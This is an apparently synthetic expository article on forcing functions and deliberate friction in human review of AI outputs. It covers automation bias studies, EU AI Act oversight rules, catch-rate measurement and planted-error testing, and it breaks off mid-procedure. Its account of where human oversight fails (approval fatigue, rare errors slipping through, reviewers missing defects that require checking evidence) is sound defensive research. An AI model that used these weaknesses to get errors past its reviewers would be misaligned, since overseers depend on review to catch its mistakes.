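# Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction in human review of AI outputs

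## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs, and what forcing functions are meant to do

A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires the person to reason. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are familiar examples from medicine. In recent years, researchers in human-computer interaction have added similar steps to the software people use to review AI outputs. For instance, a reviewer may have to wait, or give an answer before seeing the AI's. Friction is the broader term for any deliberate extra effort or delay in a review step; forcing functions are the kind meant to make reviewers think. Designers add them because reviewers often approve wrong AI outputs, including some they would have judged correctly alone.

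### How a wrong output passes

A radiologist with five months' experience of mammography might work with a program that suggests a category for each scan on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast imaging. The category largely determines what happens to the patient. Category 2 means a benign finding and a return to routine screening, while category 4 means a suspicious finding and usually a biopsy. When she opens a scan, the program shows a heatmap and its suggested category. The first ten suggestions are correct. Some scans later, the program suggests a 4 where the right answer is 2. She examines the highlighted region, sees some texture that could be worrying, and enters 4. She was free to disagree and did look at the image, but she already knew the program's answer, and the ten correct suggestions had given her good reason to expect it to be right.

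That scan is made up, but the set-up comes from an experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Those 12 were planted errors, the field's term for known mistakes put into the review stream to measure whether reviewers catch them. The table combines the study's results with group sizes from *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging.

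| Radiologists | Mean experience of mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops. The column before it is the keep rate, the share of right AI outputs that the reviewer leaves right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting or spoiling a right one. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have had a keep rate of 100%, but these radiologists spoiled nearly one right suggestion in five. Because the same people made both errors in the same task, a review step that only makes reviewers more suspicious may gain nothing.

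The gap between 80% and 20% should also be interpreted carefully, because it compares scans with a correct AI suggestion to scans with a wrong one. The radiologists never read the scans unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that errors in 12 of 40 cases are far above the rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is historical evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists, but it doesn't estimate how many AI errors they accept in a working clinic.

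Two smaller studies did compare readers' performance with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, and the mammography results suggest that experience reduces the effect without removing it. A missing alert can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false one. The other study, which Sánchez describes, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

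AI assistance can still improve review overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with identical specificity. But reviewers who do better on average with AI can still accept some of its mistakes, and friction has to help them catch some of these without losing the overall improvement.

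Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, explains much of why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older definition in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is easily confused with overreliance, which describes what happened with a single output and can occur without any bias, as when a reviewer checks carefully but does not know enough to see the mistake. Wrong advice can also mislead people when they believe it comes from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

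Reviewers can also develop approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as approval requests pile up. A programmer who supervises a coding agent may have to approve dozens of commands in an afternoon, and is unlikely to read the fortieth as carefully as the first. Sánchez notes that vigilance in clinical work similarly falls with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch gives the repetitive, standardised nature of screening as a reason to expect automation bias there.

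### Habit or calculation

Researchers offer two main explanations of why reviewers behave like this, and they lead to different advice about friction.

One explanation draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode (System 1) and a slow, analytical one (System 2). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each AI recommendation. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence and apply it to every case. This would account for a result that had puzzled researchers: showing people the AI's reasons did little to reduce overreliance and in some studies increased it. A reviewer working by rule of thumb takes the presence of an explanation as another sign that the AI is competent, without examining what the explanation says.

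If that is right, reviewers accept wrong outputs because they never start analyzing them. Interrupting reviewers at the moment of decision should then help, even if the interruption supplies no new information. It should also help more than a warning or a training course given beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues support this last point with clinical research in which interventions at the time of the decision improved diagnosis more than educational ones did. They also expected stricter interruptions to work better but be less welcome, since people dislike effort.

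The rival explanation treats acceptance as a choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) says a reviewer can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or rely on it. People tend to choose whichever strategy best balances effort and time against accuracy or reward, often without deliberating about it. For example, few people send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake could have serious consequences. On this view, AI explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment with reading-comprehension questions, reading the AI's explanation was roughly as laborious as reading the passage.

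Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer believes that 5% of outputs are wrong, that a check always exposes an error, and that catching one is worth ten minutes of her effort. Checking is then worthwhile to her only if it takes less than 30 seconds (5% of ten minutes). A run of correct outputs lowers her estimate of the error rate, and with it the time she will spend. The patient whose scan she is reading would value catching an error much more than she does, so a reviewer can choose sensibly by her own valuation and still check far less than the people affected would want.

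On this account, friction works to the extent that it makes checking more attractive relative to accepting. Requiring reviewers to answer first should help, because by the time they see the AI's answer, they have already done the work that copying it would have saved. A pause alone is more doubtful, because checking remains just as laborious and reviewers can spend the pause thinking about something else. Evidence that makes an error easy to spot should reduce overreliance without any interruption, and so should higher stakes. Reviewers will probably also look for the easiest way past any obstacle, for example by typing "agree" into a box meant for reasons. Responses to friction should also vary with what psychologists call need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A step that one reviewer finds mildly interesting will annoy another.

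Both accounts have experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with forcing functions, though they did not eliminate it. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced it without forcing functions, by changing the difficulty and rewards of a maze task. Neither result refutes the other account. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a forcing function can be seen as a change in the effort involved, and dual-process theorists have always held that System 2 thinking takes effort. The accounts differ most clearly on the plain delay, which interrupts habit without making anything easier to check.

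Both may also overestimate how much thinking helps. Sánchez disputes the common reading of dual-process theory that slower deliberation would prevent most diagnostic errors, because gaps in knowledge contribute about as much as cognitive bias does and interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. The mammography study gives this objection some support. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. A radiologist who believes this has a decent reason to defer to the AI, and making her wait will not improve her ability to read mammograms. Sterz and colleagues hold that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task) and suitable intentions. Friction acts mostly on attention.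 When the reviewer lacks knowledge, a design that brings in better evidence or a better-qualified person is more useful.

### From fuel caps to diagnostic time-outs

The idea of a forcing function comes from equipment design. The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman set it out in a 1988 book, and the contents list of the later version, *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, still names the same devices: interlocks, lock-ins and lock-outs. *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (Wan and Bolton, 2021) summarises what each does. An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody can stop it too early, and a lock-out keeps people away from a danger or blocks a specific error. The paper's opening example is a car whose engine will not start until the fuel cap is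 in place, so that the driver cannot pull away with the nozzle still in the tank. Wan and Bolton also warn that a constraint that blocks a mistake may block an improvised response to something the designer never foresaw, and they recommend the least restrictive constraint that prevents the error.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, applied the idea to diagnosis. Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) starts from the claim that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments. It proposes metacognition, the habit of watching one's own reasoning, as the remedy. Clinicians can use metacognition to develop forcing strategies at three levels (universal, generic and specific), with the specific ones dealing with known pitfalls. Unlike the fuel cap, these strategies have no physical mechanism to stop a doctor who forgets to apply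 them, so they depend on training.

A decade later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) ranked these strategies by how forceful they are. They range from absolute constraints, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can give one by mistake, to gentle nudges. In between are checklists, rules for ruling out the worst case, and the instruction to "consider the opposite" of one's first impression. The paper also lists a planned time-out in the operating room as a way to slow down. Several of its examples look like early versions of methods now used in AI review. Some emergency physicians, for instance, avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, and people in a psychology experiment judged better when they knew they would have to justify their answers.

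Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge that the medical evidence was thin. They call debiasing an inexact science, and they could cite no published example for four of the nine forcing functions in their table. Checklists had the best results. One reduced bloodstream infections from catheters, and another reduced deaths and complications after surgery. But those checklists made people carry out known procedures, and it is much easier to see whether someone has carried out a procedure than whether a doctor has really considered an alternative diagnosis. Croskerry and colleagues also reviewed a study that taught cognitive forcing strategies directly, and found minor effects.

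Buçinca and colleagues then moved the forcing function from the clinician's training to the interface, which controls when the AI's suggestion appears and what the reviewer must do first. This restores some of the reliability of the fuel cap. Software can guarantee that a reviewer enters an answer or waits thirty seconds, but not that the reviewer thinks. Much of the disagreement over friction is about how often the required action leads the reviewer to think.

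The steps that designers have tried with AI outputs fall into five families:

- In judgment-first review the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it, whereas in ordinary AI-first review the AI's answer is visible before or during the reviewer's own judgment.
- Delay holds back the AI's answer, or the means of approving it, for a set time or until the reviewer asks.
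- Written reasons oblige the reviewer to justify a decision before it takes effect.
- Questions direct the reviewer to something that bears on whether the output is right, such as a piece of evidence or an alternative answer.
- Selective escalation sends only some outputs to slower or fuller human review, chosen by risk, uncertainty or stakes.

### What EU law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help the people overseeing them guard against over-reliance. Under the Act's article on human oversight, *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on their output automatically, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems used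 in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

Awareness is a modest requirement. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. One group received AI suggestions with planted errors in half of the clinical cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the training was useless, but it does show that trained physicians could still be misled. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They add that automation bias would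 be hard to prove in any given case, since for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts many of the obvious uses. The article also does not say whether the two people should compare the faces before seeing the system's answer, and if both start from that answer, they may well share its mistake.

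Article 14 requires no specific form of friction beyond the two-person check. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider may either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A screen that asks for the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's output would qualify, and perhaps a page about automation bias in the user manual would too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that weaker oversight of this kind can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

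Providers and deployers have some time to decide, because a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

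## Measuring what reviewers miss and working out whether friction pays

A team that adds friction to a review step needs to know whether reviewers now catch more of the AI's errors, and whether the extra catches are worth the added friction. The team can't answer either question from accuracy alone (the share of final decisions that are right), though most teams would look at it first. When an AI is usually right, it makes few errors, so reviewers can become much worse at catching them while accuracy stays about the same.

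### Why average accuracy misleads

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 AI oversight questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Some raters worked unaided, and others had one of two kinds of AI help. With "Top-N" assistance, Anthropic's Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose one. With "iterative subtask delegation", Google's Gemini split the question into parts, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The researchers used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

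| Accuracy of the human answer | Unaided | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right, change from unaided | – | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The first row shows little overall difference between assisted and unaided raters because gains on the larger group of questions that the model got right made up for losses on those it got wrong, where assisted raters gave about 40% fewer right answers. For unsafe agent plans, raters' judgments were correct 89.7% of the time when unaided, 81.2% under Top-N and 84.9% under subtask delegation, while accuracy on safe plans went up. The combined score alone would not show that more unsafe plans were getting through.

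Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right answer on a lie-detection dataset, and 16% did on a dataset about which reply people prefer in a conversation. The raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not deferring to it. The answer Sonnet ranked highest probably also looked most plausible to them.

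Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters at random. They also scored "model wrong" against an answer the model gave on its own, which may differ from the advice a particular rater saw. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted. The results therefore don't measure precisely how much damage the advice did. The drop was similar with two models and two methods, which is somewhat reassuring, but both comparisons rely on the same unaided raters.

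### Catch rate, keep rate and other measures of reliance

A simple formula separates the two effects. Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are right, *k* the keep rate and *c* the catch rate. A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left it right, which happens in a share *p·k* of cases, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)·*c*. Adding the two gives

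accuracy = *p*·*k* + (1 − *p*)·*c*

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. Working backwards from the published figures, unaided raters were right on about 76% of those and Top-N raters on about 83%. The formula gives 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 62.5% for unaided raters and 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 61.7% for Top-N raters. The catch rate fell by 16 points and the keep rate rose by only 7, but overall accuracy fell by less than a point because the keep rate had nearly twice the weight. A better AI makes the weights more uneven. If 95% of outputs are right, reviewers who catch every error score only five points higher than otherwise identical reviewers who catch none.

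*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. When a task has only two possible answers, the overreliance rate is 1 − *c* and the underreliance rate is 1 − *k*. With more than two, a reviewer can also replace the AI's wrong answer with another wrong one, which is neither overreliance nor a catch. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so a reviewer who agrees with 95% of outputs may be careful or inattentive, depending on which 5% she rejects.

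Two newer measures also use the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the AI's. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she kept an initially right answer when the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she changed an initially wrong answer to the right one when the AI was right. These measures distinguish a reviewer who resists bad advice from one who was already wrong before seeing it.

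That distinction also implies a limit on what friction can do. Suppose a reviewer working alone would answer correctly in a share *u* of the cases the AI gets wrong. Her catch rate is then *u* times her relative self-reliance, plus the share of cases she would have got wrong alone but gets right after seeing the AI's mistake. Seeing a wrong answer seldom leads people to the right one, so *u* is roughly the highest catch rate friction can achieve. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so friction that fully restored their independent judgment would raise the catch rate only to about 37%.

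Measuring self-reliance this way requires the reviewer to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and that requirement is itself a forcing function. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence, so their results may not describe AI-first review, which most software offers. To measure AI-first review without changing it, a researcher can give the same cases to a separate group of unaided reviewers and use that group's accuracy as an estimate of *u*.

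### When the extra catches are worth the cost

Evaluating review also requires a baseline. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible standards of success: the human and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the unaided human.

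A reviewer is more accurate than the AI alone only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones. In Shi and colleagues' data, raters with Top-N assistance scored below both Sonnet alone and unaided raters. Raters with subtask delegation scored 64.5%, slightly above both Gemini alone (about 63%) and unaided raters (62.5%). Yet they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors than unaided raters did, so assistance can raise accuracy above both baselines while making reviewers worse at catching the AI's errors.

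An invented example shows how this affects the decision whether to add friction. An AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. Reviewers currently catch 20% of its errors and keep 98% of its correct outputs. A new step adds 30 seconds to each review, raises the catch rate to 45% and lowers the keep rate to 95%. The table also shows what would happen if the AI improved to 990 correct outputs while the reviewers' rates stayed the same.

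| | 900 right, no friction | 900 right, friction | 990 right, no friction | 990 right, friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs kept | 882 | 855 | 970.2 | 940.5 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 45 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Total correct | 902 | 900 | 972.2 | 945 |
| Added reviewer time | – | 8.3 hours | – | 8.3 hours |

When the AI gets 900 outputs right, friction more than doubles the number of errors reviewers catch but slightly lowers accuracy, because they catch 25 more errors and spoil 27 more good outputs. This leaves 900 right outputs, the same number as with no reviewer. Each extra catch takes 20 minutes of reviewer time. When the AI gets 990 right, friction yields 2.5 extra catches and about 30 extra spoiled outputs, and each extra catch takes 3.3 hours. In this case, reviewers do worse than the AI alone even without friction.

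Some of the higher catch rate may come from reviewers objecting more often, rather than getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Research on airport baggage screening analyses similar decisions with signal detection theory. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the theory's four possible outcomes for screeners. In AI review, catching an error is a hit and spoiling a right output is a false alarm. Objecting more often can raise the hit rate, but it also produces more false alarms. Under the theory's simplest model, reviewers in the example who became readier to object, but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, would reach a catch rate of about 33% by the time their keep rate had fallen to 95%. Only the remaining 12 points of the increase to 45% reflect better discrimination, since a designer could have got the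 rest by telling reviewers to reject more.

Whether the step is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, *S* the cost of a spoiled output and *T* the cost of the extra reviewer time for each output. Write Δ*c* for the rise in the catch rate and Δ*k* for the fall in the keep rate. Friction pays when

(1 − *p*)·Δ*c*·*M* > *p*·Δ*k*·*S* + *T*

The left side is the average saving per output from extra catches, and the right side is the average loss from extra spoiled outputs and time. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)·Δ*c* gives the smallest cost of a missed error that would justify the step:

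*M* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)]·[Δ*k* / Δ*c*]·*S* + *T* / [(1 − *p*)·Δ*c*]

Suppose a colleague can fix a spoiled output in ten minutes. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, friction is worthwhile when catching an error is worth more than 31 minutes of reviewer time (11 for spoiled outputs and 20 for the reviews themselves). If 990 are right, the threshold rises to about 5.3 hours. Catching a wrong date in an internal memo might not be worth even 31 minutes, while catching a cancer is worth far more than 5.3 hours. But spoiled outputs can also do serious harm in medicine, for example by leading to an unnecessary biopsy. With 990 right, friction spoils about 12 more outputs for each extra error caught, so missing a cancer would have to be at least 12 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy for friction to be worthwhile, even before counting reviewer time.

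A designer can make the condition easier to meet by reducing the time reviewers spend on each case, or by changing the friction step so that reviewers overturn fewer correct outputs, for example by showing them evidence rather than just encouraging doubt. The condition is also easier to meet where the AI is wrong more often, which is a reason to give those cases more of the reviewers' limited time.

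### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, whereas the example assumed that they catch the same share whether the AI is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

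Researchers have found this rare-target effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, which in review would mean a lower keep rate.

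A catch rate measured with frequent errors will therefore probably be too high for a system that seldom errs. If the rare-target effect carries over, radiologists who met one wrong suggestion in 100 would catch an even smaller share than those in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, who met 12 in 50. The visual-search studies asked people to find objects in images, which is different from reviewing a contract or a computer program. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account also predicts less checking when errors are rarer.

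### How planted errors reveal misses

In live use, a team can count the errors that reviewers catch but usually not the ones they miss. It could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of approved outputs, but if 1% of those are wrong, the experts would have to check about 5,000 to find 50 errors. If the team plants errors instead, it already knows where they are and can count how many reviewers miss without that search.

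Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she spotted it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use the images to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who detects too few inserted threats to take remedial training and pass a test before resuming work.

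Screeners usually detect 80% to 90% of the inserted threats, and the rate was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. But some of the images look fake. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images. After adjustment for how the images were sampled, 24% contained visible artifacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The screeners saw an implausible scenario in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of the two faults. These faults were much more common when the software placed a threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

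Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But the high detection rate is weak evidence of how often screeners catch real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other research that found miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, and the gap between them shows how strongly a catch rate can depend on what the tester plants.

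### Making planted errors realistic

The best source of planted errors is the AI's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. A team should look for these in complaints, audits and later failures as well as in reviewers' corrections, because corrections alone will mostly yield errors that are easy to catch. The rest of the output, including any explanation of the wrong answer, should look as it would if the AI had made the mistake itself. A second expert can confirm that the output is wrong and that a competent reviewer could discover this from the material on the screen. Before using the errors, the team can ask some reviewers to tell planted errors from natural ones in a mixed set, and revise the planted ones if the reviewers can.

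Variety matters because reviewers learn what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of trials contained one. Half the students got 50 extra trials scattered through the task, each with a known T and immediate feedback, and the rest got a batch of extra trials in the middle. Both groups found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed very low. In a second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's attention to shapes like the letter they saw most, without making them inspect more of the display.

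If AI review works similarly, a team that plants only wrong dates will teach its reviewers to check dates. It will then measure a high catch rate, even though the reviewers may be no better at noticing a wrong diagnosis. Planted errors are well suited to measuring a review step, but it is less certain that they improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

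*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of error matters. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI-generated plan and a notebook of data analysis to review without AI help. The analysis covered which employees used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and how usage related to meetings and email. The researchers had planted eight defects.

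| Planted defect | How a reviewer could find it | Caught by, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing employees who never used Copilot, so that nobody can calculate an adoption rate | Reading the text | 14 |
| Using only one measure of adoption | Reading the text | 12 |
| Comparing organisations but not levels of seniority | Reading the text | 12 |
| Presenting a bar chart of correlations to stakeholders | Reading the text | 8 |
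| Treating any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | Reading the text | 5 |
| Scaling a chart's axis so that near-zero correlations look very different | Checking the chart against the numbers | 3 |
| Describing steps that the code does not perform | Checking the text against the code | 0 |
| Failing to say that the analysis found no relationship | Checking the text against the results | 0 |

Participants caught 34% of the defects overall, but they caught 51% of those visible from reading the text and 5% of those that required checking a claim against evidence. Part of this gap is an artifact, because the five visible defects appeared in both documents and the other three appeared only in the notebook. In the notebook alone, participants caught 28% of the visible defects and 5% of the others. A team that planted only visible defects would still greatly overestimate how well the same people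 catch defects that require checking evidence.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating because they studied one small group and one type of task. The instructions also asked participants whether the plan and notebook were good, which invites criticism, so people approving routine work might catch less. Another part of the study suggests that reviewers also miss defects that nobody planted. When the same professionals used an AI agent to build a model of which employees would leave the company, 11 of the 15 notebooks with a trained model used the same variables to define leaving and to predict it, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed this circular error.

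### How many errors a test needs

A team that wants to know whether friction has raised the catch rate can compare reviewers who have the new step with reviewers who don't. Telling a catch rate of 20% from one of 45% takes about 50 planted errors in each condition. The number comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions,

*n* = 7.85 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)²

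where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two catch rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. With 0.20 and 0.45 the result is 51.

This assumes 51 independent judgments. Ten judgments by one person are less informative than single judgments by ten people, because a careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and *ρ*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar one reviewer's judgments are to each other. If each reviewer sees ten errors and *ρ* is 0.2, the team needs about 143 judgments per condition, or 14 to 15 reviewers. Ma and colleagues' results show that some errors are also caught more often than others, so both conditions should use the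 same set of errors.

Measuring the harm to correct outputs takes a larger sample. By the same formula, distinguishing a 98% keep rate from a 95% one takes about 585 correct outputs in each condition, even if every judgment is independent. In the invented example, that three-point drop cancelled the entire accuracy benefit. A trial with 50 planted errors and 50 correct outputs would probably detect the benefit but miss the harm, and the team would adopt a step that might not be worthwhile.

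Minor differences between conditions can also reverse a result. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unaided answers to each question but only about three assisted ones, because older ratings had been mistakenly included in the unaided group. They used the most common answer from each group, so the unaided group did better because it had more votes, and assistance looked harmful. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because their format was unexpected, but only 0.08% of answers from subtask delegation, which accounted for most of that method's apparent advantage. They corrected both problems before reporting their results.

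### When planted errors cause trouble

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray monitor. It was a test image, but the software failed to identify it as one. Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the words "This is a test" normally appear after a short delay. Screeners searched the bags by hand but could not find the device. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

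The screener in Atlanta did her job, and the harm came from a false alarm. With AI outputs, a miss can be more dangerous. An airport screener who overlooks an inserted gun lets through a bag that never contained one, but a doctor who approves a planted wrong dose has approved a real instruction that a nurse may carry out. The software therefore has to hold back every planted output after the reviewer's decision and replace it with the correct one. It should also block any output if it cannot tell whether it was planted. Where approval takes effect at once, as when a coding agent runs a command, planted errors are safest in a copy of the system that cannot affect anything real.

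Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that baggage screeners could start looking for artifacts in the image instead of weapons in the bag. Reviewers have more reason to do this when their scores have consequences for them, since spotting the tests is then the easiest way to pass. A team can check for this by comparing the catch rate on planted errors with the catch rate on natural errors that an audit later finds. If only the first rate keeps rising, reviewers are probably learning to recognise the planted errors.

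Planting many errors also changes the work the team is trying to measure. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the team replaces another 5% of outputs with planted errors, reviewers will see about six errors in every 100 outputs. They may then search harder than usual and reject more correct outputs, so neither the catch rate nor the keep rate would apply once the planting stops. Planting errors at a rate close to the AI's own avoids most of this distortion but makes the test longer. At one planted error per 100 outputs, it takes 5,000 reviews in each condition to include 50 planted errors.

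## Asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's

Judgment-first review makes the reviewer work on the case herself before she can approve the AI's output. Since 2019, researchers have compared this design with AI-first review on tasks ranging from loan applications to heart sounds. Reviewers who answer first often follow the AI less, but they have caught more of its mistakes in only some experiments.

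### The procedure

Most of the experiments use a version of what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) divides it into three stages: an initial human prediction, the AI's advice and the human's final decision. A working review screen needs a little more detail:

1. The reviewer studies the case with the AI's answer hidden, enters her own answer and rates her confidence in it.
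2. The software locks both entries.
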